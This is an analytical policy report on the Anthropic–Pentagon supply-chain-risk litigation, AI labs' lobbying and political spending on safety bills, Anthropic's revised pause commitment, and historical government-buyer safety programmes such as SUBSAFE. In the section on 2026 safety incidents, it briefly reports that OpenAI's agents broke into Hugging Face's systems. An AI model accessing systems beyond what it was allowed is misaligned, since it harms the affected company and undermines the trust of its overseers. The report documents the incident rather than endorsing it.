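Her decision matters more outside the Pentagon, because it protects Anthropic's civilian government work from Trump's order and its commercial sales from Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorized that ban. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

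### The D.C. Circuit's April order

Two weeks after Lin's injunction, D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) came with an unsigned statement and no recorded dissent. The judges compared the harm to Anthropic if the designation stayed in force with the harm to the government and the public if the court suspended it. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, which they said raised "novel and difficult questions".

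The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they treated its losses as mainly financial, because the company had not shown that the designation had silenced it during the lawsuit. They also used Amodei's statements against him. He had reassured the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and told employees that people saw Anthropic as heroes and that its app was second in the App Store.

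Anthropic's willingness to keep speaking therefore weakened its request. Lin asked whether the measures would deter an ordinary speaker, which a company can prove while still speaking. The D.C. Circuit instead asked what harm Anthropic itself would suffer in the next few months. Lin's question matters more for other AI companies, because a company that stays silent out of fear has no lawsuit in which to prove that it was deterred.

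The judges counted the war with Iran in the government's favor, because suspending the designation would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of important technology during "a significant ongoing military conflict". But they agreed to hear the case quickly and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

### The September ruling

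At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) also reported. The judges split the same way when they voted in September.

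According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas, writing for the court, concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. This report's most detailed account of his reasoning comes from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of it.

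The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the surrounding words in the statute, which concern sabotage and malice, should determine that meaning, and Hegseth had not found the company malicious. The majority held that § 4713 requires no malice and distinguished Lin's ruling because § 3252 uses different words. The majority's reading is plausible because Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and a person can extract data or manipulate a product without meaning harm.

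Because the government had dropped its claim about interference after delivery, the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training and updating the model. It also cited Claude's past refusals and Anthropic's stated concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. With the contract terms still unsettled, the majority accepted that Hegseth could treat the company's influence over the model as a security risk.

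This reasoning is too broad, because it covers almost every supplier of advanced software, including the labs that replaced Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk for refusing to send unprotected employees into a war zone, or a cloud provider for threatening to cut off a customer that had not paid. The Pentagon must still find that no less drastic measure is reasonably available. But the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's challenge to that finding, so the requirement may not restrain a future secretary much.

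On retaliation, the majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered serious harm. It found "no causal connection" between the two, reasoning that Hegseth acted when the contract negotiations failed. The sequence of events is consistent with both that reading and Lin's. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its military work, and Hegseth acted only after the company rejected his terms. But the rejection and Amodei's public statement came on the same day, so the dates alone cannot show which provoked him.

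Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic met that definition, but that would be a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not".

### How much did the war matter?

Judges usually defer most to the government's predictions of danger, because officials have intelligence and experience that courts lack, and defer less on what the Constitution means. In April the D.C. Circuit cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld a travel ban that the president had justified on security grounds. Lin cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court sided with the government but said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She was willing to defer to a prediction, but found that the Pentagon had given no concrete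 basis for expecting sabotage.

In April, the judges in the D.C. case treated the Iran war as a reason not to disrupt the military while they considered the dispute, which is a fairly ordinary use of caution. In September, the majority gave the war as one reason to excuse the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic a proper hearing before designating it, noting that the war began within days of the dispute. The majority added that Anthropic did get to respond afterward, though this didn't change Hegseth's mind.

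The second use is harder to defend. On August 18 the same court had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of Chinese military companies. The fighting does distinguish Anthropic's case from Hesai's, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and controlled when any new version went into use. It could have sent Anthropic its evidence, allowed a week for a reply, and refused all updates in the meantime.

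The need for surprise was not a good reason for skipping the hearing either. A government that freezes a terrorist group's bank accounts cannot warn the group first, because the group would move the money. But Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the designation three days before he announced it. The majority could count that warning as a kind of notice, but it did not include the technical claims in Michael's memo, some of which Anthropic could have corrected.

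### Public advocacy and contract terms

The Supreme Court's main ruling on contractors who criticize the government is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and publicly criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. The government can also win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection.

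*Umbehr* suggests that the government may not take work away from Anthropic for calling for limits on military AI in essays and interviews, but that the Pentagon may buy from someone else if Anthropic won't sell a model on its terms. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government on the D.C. Circuit's docket, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing the terms was not speech, but that a retaliation claim could still succeed.

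Both courts broadly accepted this line. They disagreed about which side of it the government was reacting to, and that is very hard to decide when a company's advocacy and its terms concern the same subject. Michael's memo shows the difficulty. It gives four reasons why the risk from Anthropic had grown:

- the company insisted on terms stricter than the law
- it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions
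- it became hostile in the press
- one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation

The first reason is about contract terms and the third is about public speech. The second began as a negotiating point. Michael later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to work that way, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. The fourth reason does not fit clearly under contract terms or public speech, because the executive was speaking privately to another company.

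Comparing Anthropic with other suppliers could help separate the two motives. OpenAI signed an "all lawful uses" term, publicly opposed Anthropic's designation, and kept its contract. That suggests the Pentagon will tolerate some criticism from a company that accepts its terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's reading. But OpenAI's criticism was mild. A company that refused the same terms and said nothing in public would be a more useful comparison, but no such case is known.

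The line becomes even less useful if the government may exclude a supplier because it distrusts the company. A company's public statements are evidence of what it might do. When Amodei says that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, he is taking part in a political debate but also telling a customer about the product. The Pentagon should be able to use that information when deciding what to buy. Treating his opposition to a policy as evidence that he might sabotage a model would be different, and the majority came close to doing so when it gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the AI-first strategy.

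Lin's approach has the opposite problem. She treated Anthropic's explanations of its two limits as protected speech, even when Anthropic gave them privately to the Pentagon. Almost every supplier explains why it wants a clause, so a company that loses a contract after a disagreement could often claim retaliation. The government's lawyer took an even less convincing position at the July hearing. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

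The size of the penalty is a better guide to whether the government has gone too far than the subject of the speech. A judge can compare a penalty with the problem it is supposed to solve without guessing what an official was thinking. If the Pentagon had only ended its contract, Anthropic would have had a weak case, because a buyer needs no special reason to reject terms it dislikes. Banning the company from every federal agency does little to solve a dispute over military terms, and banning contractors from unrelated business with it does even less. Lin said such measures used the government's power to regulate rather than its power as a customer, and the government's lawyer conceded that *Umbehr*'s balancing test does not cover actions beyond managing contracts.

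The § 4713 designation falls between these extremes. It covers only work for the Pentagon, but it stops other contractors from using Claude in that work and publicly marks Anthropic as a security risk. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the Pentagon can impose this penalty on a supplier after a failed negotiation, even if the supplier has also criticized the Pentagon. Anthropic could hardly have kept its advocacy separate from its negotiations, as a careful company might try to, because it could not explain the two limits without repeating its public arguments for them.

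### The case in November 2026

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Courts grant few such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than usual because of Henderson's dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the importance of the issue to other contractors. According to the Clearinghouse, the case was still open in mid-November.

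The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, though it did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. ruling. It could agree that the two statutes differ and still reach its own view of why the government acted.

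For now, companies have to follow both decisions. A bank or a civilian agency can buy Claude despite Hegseth's February ban. A contractor whose Pentagon agreement includes the standard supply-chain clauses may have to find out where its work relies on Claude, report that use, and stop it if ordered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that it is unclear whether these requirements cover administrative tasks, such as a contractor's own office work, and expects that companies will have to decide case by case.

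## Has military business muted the companies' support for safety regulation?

The four companies' public positions give little evidence that military business has muted their support for safety regulation. Anthropic endorsed a California safety law two months after it won its Pentagon award, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules while its models ran on the military's classified networks. Google and Meta opposed California's toughest safety bill before either had a deal to supply language models to the armed forces. There is better evidence that government punishment affects what a company asks for. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic circulated a draft federal law that would make it hard for officials to stop an AI model.

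### How muting could work

The simplest mechanism is fear of losing a contract. A lab's policy staff may decide that supporting a state bill isn't worth annoying an administration that opposes the bill and also buys the lab's models.

Fear of retaliation can silence even a lab with no military contract, because the government can also restrict exports, open investigations or refuse visas.

A company can also support regulation in public while asking lawmakers to exempt its government work. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. A lab could go further and ask a state to treat cooperation with a federal agency as compliance with state law. The lab could then truthfully say it backed the law, although the law would require less of it.

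Self-censorship is the hardest mechanism to detect. A policy team that expects its managers to reject a strong letter may never draft one, leaving no record for outsiders to find.

The standard theory behind these predictions is resource dependence, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organization tends to comply with whoever controls something it needs. How far it complies depends on how important the resource is, how freely the other side can withhold it, and whether the organization can get it elsewhere. Organizations also try to escape dependence, for instance by finding other customers or lobbying to change the rules.

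Military contracts matter little to a lab like Anthropic, which gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies and has plenty of other customers. But only one government can grant permission to sell a model abroad. The theory therefore predicts that the labs will resist the Pentagon as a customer more readily than they resist the government as a regulator.

### What studies of contractors have found

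In a 1979 paper, Salancik tested the theory by examining how large defense contractors responded to an inquiry about their efforts to employ women, which the government was then pressing its suppliers to do. Companies that depended more on government sales were generally more responsive. This suggests that a buyer's influence can extend to matters unrelated to the product. But the government of the 1970s wanted its contractors to accept a new social rule. The Trump administration has mostly opposed new rules for AI, so the same dependence could now discourage companies from supporting them.

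Later studies have looked mainly at money and connections. Christopher Witko's *Campaign Contributions, Access, and Government Contracting* (2011) tracked companies from 1979 to 2006 and found that the ones that gave more to federal candidates later received more contracts, even after accounting for their earlier contracts. Companies that expect to win work may give more in advance, so this doesn't prove that the donations produced the contracts.

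Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013) avoided part of that problem by comparing S&P 500 companies' contracts before and after elections in which power changed hands, including the Republican takeover of Congress in 1994. Companies whose directors had connections to the winning party gained contracts, and those connected to the losing party lost them. A contractor therefore has a financial reason not to look like a friend of the losing party. Anthropic looked like one in 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took its hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*.

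None of these studies measures what a contractor chooses not to say. Spending datasets don't distinguish a company that lobbies for a safety bill from one that lobbies against it, and federal lobbying filings name the bills and agencies a company lobbied on but not which side it took. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The companies were clearly not withdrawing from politics as they took on military work, but these totals don't show whether they had changed what they asked for.

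### The ban on contractors' donations

Federal law requires one kind of muting, because 52 U.S.C. § 30119 bars federal contractors from contributing to candidates, parties or political committees in federal elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's $440M Political Spending*, the ban starts when the government requests proposals or contract talks begin, whichever comes first. It ends when the contractor finishes the work or the talks end, whichever comes later.

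Three people with individual federal contracts challenged the ban on political donations by federal contractors in *Wagner v. FEC*. All the participating judges of the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in 2015 because it prevents companies from buying contracts with donations, or appearing to, and protects contractors from officials who might demand donations in return for work. The court did not rule on donations to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, because the plaintiffs did not contest that part of the ban. The Federal Election Commission has enforced that part anyway. In 2017 it fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton.

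The ban still lets a contractor lobby, set up a political committee funded by its employees, and give to state candidates where state law allows. Its executives and shareholders may spend as much of their own money as they like. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna could therefore give $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict state rules, even though OpenAI sells to the Pentagon. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the network also had $100 million tied to a venture-capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and that OpenAI's global policy chief had reportedly helped conceive the network. OpenAI says it is independent of the network.

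Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds super PACs supporting candidates who favor AI regulation. It announced the gift on February 12, 2026, while it was negotiating with the Pentagon and still held its prototype agreement. Whether the ban on political contributions by federal contractors covers this gift depends on whether a prototype agreement counts as a contract under the statute and on how the nonprofit is allowed to use the money. In March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* described Anthropic as the nonprofit's only disclosed donor.

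Meta instead put $65 million into political committees for state races, which the federal ban doesn't cover. It is also less clear that the ban applies to Meta, because the law covers parties to a government contract and Meta supplies much of its military technology through other companies.

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The advertisements rarely revealed what the donors wanted. One praised a Utah Republican for her loyalty to Trump, and another an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The spending may affect candidates more than voters. One Leading the Future affiliate spent $747,550 on a Texas candidate who won his primary outright, which Transformer interpreted partly as a warning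 to other politicians.

The administration's allies wanted more control over this money and were reportedly annoyed that the industry was not spending all of it on Trump's agenda, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. A new group called Innovation Council, led by a former Trump aide and funded by undisclosed donors, planned to spend $100 million on that agenda. Demands like this put pressure on a company whether or not it sells to the Pentagon.

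On October 29, 2026, two Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Robert Garcia, proposed extending the donation ban to contractors' executives, major shareholders and affiliated corporations. Their main target was Elon Musk, who spent more than $440 million on the 2026 elections while his companies held large federal contracts. The ban would also cover the year after a contract ends. Petry (2026), in *Closing Pay-to-Play Loopholes*, had urged Congress to close such gaps to reduce corruption. As a side effect, the leaders of an AI lab that accepted a military contract could not fund federal campaigns, whether they want stricter AI laws or oppose them.

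### What each company said about each bill

The table lists the companies' military deals alongside their positions on the main bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is milder and relies mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is a similar transparency law. The 2025 moratorium, a proposal in Congress, would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years.

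| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main military deals | Palantir, November 2024; Pentagon award, July 2025 | Anduril, December 2024; Pentagon contract, June 2025; classified networks, February 2026 | Pentagon award, July 2025; classified networks, 2026 | Llama opened to defense users, November 2024; Anduril headsets, May 2025 |
| SB 1047 (mid-2024) | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
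| Moratorium (mid-2025) | Opposed | Wanted federal law to override state laws | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Endorsed | Asked for federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | No public endorsement | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| RAISE Act (December 2025) | Supported at signing | Supported at signing | No prominent position | Belonged to an industry group that campaigned against it |
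| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Opposed | Supported | No known position | No known position |

In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only with changes, including removing penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers adopted many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) oversimplifies this position by stating that the company publicly opposed the bill.

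### Did their positions change after the military deals?

Anthropic became a louder supporter of regulation as its military business grew. In June 2025, a month before its Pentagon award, Amodei publicly attacked the proposed moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when several industry groups were lobbying against it, and gave its $20 million during the Pentagon negotiations. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, so endorsing it doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to accept as much regulation as before. But it was the strongest bill on offer in California that year, and a company afraid of losing a new contract would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

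Military work may even have made Anthropic's advocacy easier. In October 2025, after Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture regulators, Amodei published a statement defending its support for SB 53 and citing its July Pentagon contract as an example of how it worked with the administration. The contract helped him answer the charge that people who want AI regulation are hostile to American power, but only as long as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic as a supplier.

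At first glance, OpenAI's record better fits the claim that military business has muted support for safety regulation. In May 2023, Altman told senators that he would create a federal agency to license powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI partnered with Anduril between the two hearings and announced its Pentagon contract a month after the second.

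But OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, four months before the Anduril deal. In its letter, the company argued that Washington, not California, should regulate the most capable models, citing AI's importance to national security. It made this argument before it had much military business to protect. In September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It was by then a far more important military supplier than in 2024, so any muting effect of military work should have been strongest at that point.

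Google and Meta wrote letters opposing SB 1047 in June 2024. Meta objected that developers of open models can't control what other people do with them, a complaint that follows directly from how it distributes Llama. Military business is slightly harder to rule out as a motive for Google, which had shared a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract with three other companies since December 2022. But Google also has strong commercial reasons to dislike a law that would make it liable for its models, and there is no sign that it favored such a law before 2022.

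xAI changed in the direction the muting claim predicts. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, and xAI received its Pentagon award in July 2025. By 2026 the company was suing to block Colorado's AI law, alongside the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The two laws are very different, though. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, while Colorado's was mainly about discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Musk had also become one of the Republican Party's biggest donors, which is a simpler explanation than a contract worth at most $200 million.

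### Support in principle and the text of bills

A company can call for regulation and then lobby against the parts of a bill that would constrain it, so endorsements alone are weak evidence. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom about SB 53 asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, though it did not ask him to reject the bill. This is close to the national-security exemption described above, because the agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and an agreement with it would have excused a lab from some state duties. But OpenAI also accepted European rules as a substitute, which suggests that it cared more about avoiding duplicate rules than about pleasing the US government.

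OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is harder to reconcile with its calls for regulation. SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic opposed it, Wired reported in April 2026, although both companies were, or recently had been, Pentagon suppliers.

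OpenAI's public position and Brockman's political spending also conflicted over the RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed the law when New York's governor signed it in December 2025, but a month earlier Leading the Future had announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it. OpenAI could say that Brockman's money was his own, but a politician deciding whether to write the next safety bill would notice the campaign more than the press statement.

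In California, the companies' 2026 lobbying was often about other subjects. In January, OpenAI agreed with the advocacy group Common Sense Media to back a child-safety ballot measure for chatbots. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 over a year pushing policies that favor building data centers. The Pentagon has no obvious interest in chatbots for children and would probably welcome more data centers, so neither case is much evidence of whether military business has muted the companies' support for safety regulation. Anthropic's spending does show that even the lab most identified with safety lobbies for ordinary business purposes.

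### Anthropic's pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that weakened its best-known promise. The earlier policy committed the company to pause development of a model if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Hegseth met Amodei the same day, three days before the Pentagon's deadline.

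Anthropic attributed the change to competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. The company also argued that governments had not created the common rules it had hoped for when it first made the promise. A source familiar with the matter told CNN that the change was unrelated to the Pentagon talks.

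Critics doubted that the new promises would restrain Anthropic as much as the old one. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read an early draft and told Time that the change suggested Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with its models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic gave up this safety commitment in the same week that it sought public credit for defending two others.

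Anthropic's weakening of its pause commitment may be connected to its military business, since a military buyer that wants a "steady partner" would dislike a supplier that has promised to stop work if its models become too dangerous. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude, and weakening the commitment gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Two days later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand about military use. Painter's early draft also means that the change was under way before the final week of talks, though not necessarily before Hegseth's order in January.

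Later events point more clearly to competition. Anthropic did not restore the commitment after it lost its Pentagon business. If fear of the Pentagon had caused the change, the company would then have had less reason to keep it. In September 2026 Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that it would not act alone except to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

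The pause commitment was also voluntary, and giving it up is different from opposing a law. A company that won't pause unless its rivals do has more reason to want a law that binds them all.

### What the punishment did to Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). According to Lansing, Anthropic added that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors. If disclosure brings closer scrutiny, every lab has a reason to disclose less, which is a problem for safety policy in general.

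Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic was afraid. In the same document, the company said it had supported political organizations and would probably continue to. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' conclusion that the company had no plans to change its behavior.

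Anthropic's proposals did change, however. In October 2026 its lobbyists were quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their most capable models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators examine them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order it.

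The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The draft contradicts that position unless the bill is strong. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects comments from several critics who thought the bill was weaker than the company's June framework. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill could leave the public less protected than existing law does, because state courts would lose powers they already have to stop a dangerous model.

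Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Anthropic's draft gave evaluators better access to information but gave the government much less power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock suggested this was because a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those powers. The journalist Kelsey Piper likewise concluded that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will.

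This is the most persuasive evidence of muting in the record, although it doesn't fit the original claim well because Anthropic had no Pentagon contract left to protect. But it had recently been through Trump's ban, the designation and the June export order. Its draft would stop the Pentagon from suspending a model and require Commerce to persuade a judge before doing so. A company that has just been punished for political reasons has good reason to want a judge involved rather than give regulators broad emergency powers, even if this makes it harder to stop a dangerous model in time.

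Anthropic's commercial interests would have led it to much the same draft. The draft's limits would protect its revenue, and the company was a month away from selling shares to the public. In 2024, long before the dispute, it had also objected to letting California impose penalties before harm occurred. Fear of retaliation probably strengthened a preference the company already had.

There is no sign that the designation silenced OpenAI, which called for mandatory rules six months later. But the administration can more easily accept the kind of regulation OpenAI prefers. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI wanted AI regulated only at the federal level, while Anthropic supported state laws in New York and California. The White House also wanted one national standard, though a "minimally burdensome" one. A company can therefore support regulation and still avoid the administration's main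 complaint, which is about state regulation.

### Why four companies can't settle the question

None of the four labs depends heavily on military money, so their behavior can show at most what happens when a rich company takes on a small but demanding military customer, not what heavy dependence would do. There is also no good comparison group, because all the leading American labs supply the military, and a smaller company without military contracts would differ from them in many other ways.

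Commercial interest, apart from Pentagon business, explains much of the companies' lobbying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, but the group has a clear motive, since its members want to sell AI under one set of rules. It opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut in 2026, but the governor signed the law.

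The administration's hostility to regulation is harder to separate from military dependence, because the same president controls the Pentagon and opposes state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws. Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican safety bill there, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House helped defeat it without having to threaten any company with the loss of a contract.

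The safety incidents of 2026 could have hidden a muting effect from military business by giving OpenAI a stronger reason to support regulation. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other labs disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI called for mandatory rules two months later. It may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have expected Congress to act and wanted to influence the result.

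Internal documents would be much better evidence than public letters. They could show muting directly, for example by recording that a manager withdrew a policy team's draft support for a bill because of a pending military contract. Former employees could describe such a decision even if the documents remained secret. Without either, outsiders can only compare a lab's public positions on bills the administration cares about with its positions on bills the administration ignores.

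The FRONTIER Act may soon test whether military business has muted the companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Trahan is rewriting the act so that states could keep stricter laws, and wants developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. The labs will have to take a position on a bill that the new majority may like and the Pentagon's political leaders may not. If OpenAI and Google support a strong version while negotiating military contracts, the claim that military business has muted them will look even weaker. If they praise the bill's aims but lobby to remove the audits, commercial interest will explain that as well as a wish to please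 the Pentagon does, unless they treat the bill differently from those on which the administration has no view.

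## When have government buyers made products safer?

The leverage claim holds only if a military customer can make a product safer by refusing to buy an unsafe one. The US Navy did this with submarines after 1963. The Pentagon tried it with computers twenty years later and got much less than it wanted. At the nuclear weapons plants, the government put output ahead of safety. Federal car buying and city rules on green buildings had more modest successes than the Navy. In these cases, the results depended more on who checked compliance, how much the buyer bought and who suffered when the product failed than on how strict the standard was.

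### Submarines

On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. In the Navy's view, given in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), at least one pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the boat up. The Navy had some warning. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, as many as it could without delaying the ship, and found 14 percent substandard, a rate that would mean more than 400 bad joints on the whole boat.

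Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program meant only to ensure that submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE sets requirements for the design, materials, fabrication and testing of every part that affects flooding or recovery.

The Navy certifies a submarine based on "objective quality evidence", meaning signed records of each weld, material check and pressure test. If the records are missing, the Navy refuses certification "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

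Three separate offices at the Navy's engineering headquarters share the certification decision. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and rules on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. The program manager presents the evidence for certification in front of the other two, and any of them can stop the process. The official under the most pressure to deliver on time therefore cannot waive a safety requirement. The Navy also assigns a supervisor to each contractor and audits the contractors' procedures.

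A submarine must be certified before it can begin sea trials, and it must pass a review after the trials before it can operate without restrictions. Contractors need the Navy's approval before they do any SUBSAFE work.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. From 1963 until Sullivan testified in 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines (Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher), a rate that would have meant six or seven losses over the next 40 years. Better design probably also explains part of the improvement, but losing no certified boat in 40 years is still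 a very good record.

The program also weakened at times. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and led them to treat requirements as goals. The Navy did not make the safety office an independent organization until 1985. Signed records can also be false. In 2020 Bradken, whose foundry cast steel for submarine hulls, agreed to pay $10.9 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had sold the Navy substandard parts. The foundry's former head of metallurgy later admitted falsifying test results.

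### Computer security

In 1983 the Pentagon published criteria, known as the Orange Book, that it hoped would change computer makers' products, even though those companies could also sell to banks, universities and factories. A shipyard that builds nuclear submarines, by contrast, has no other American customer.

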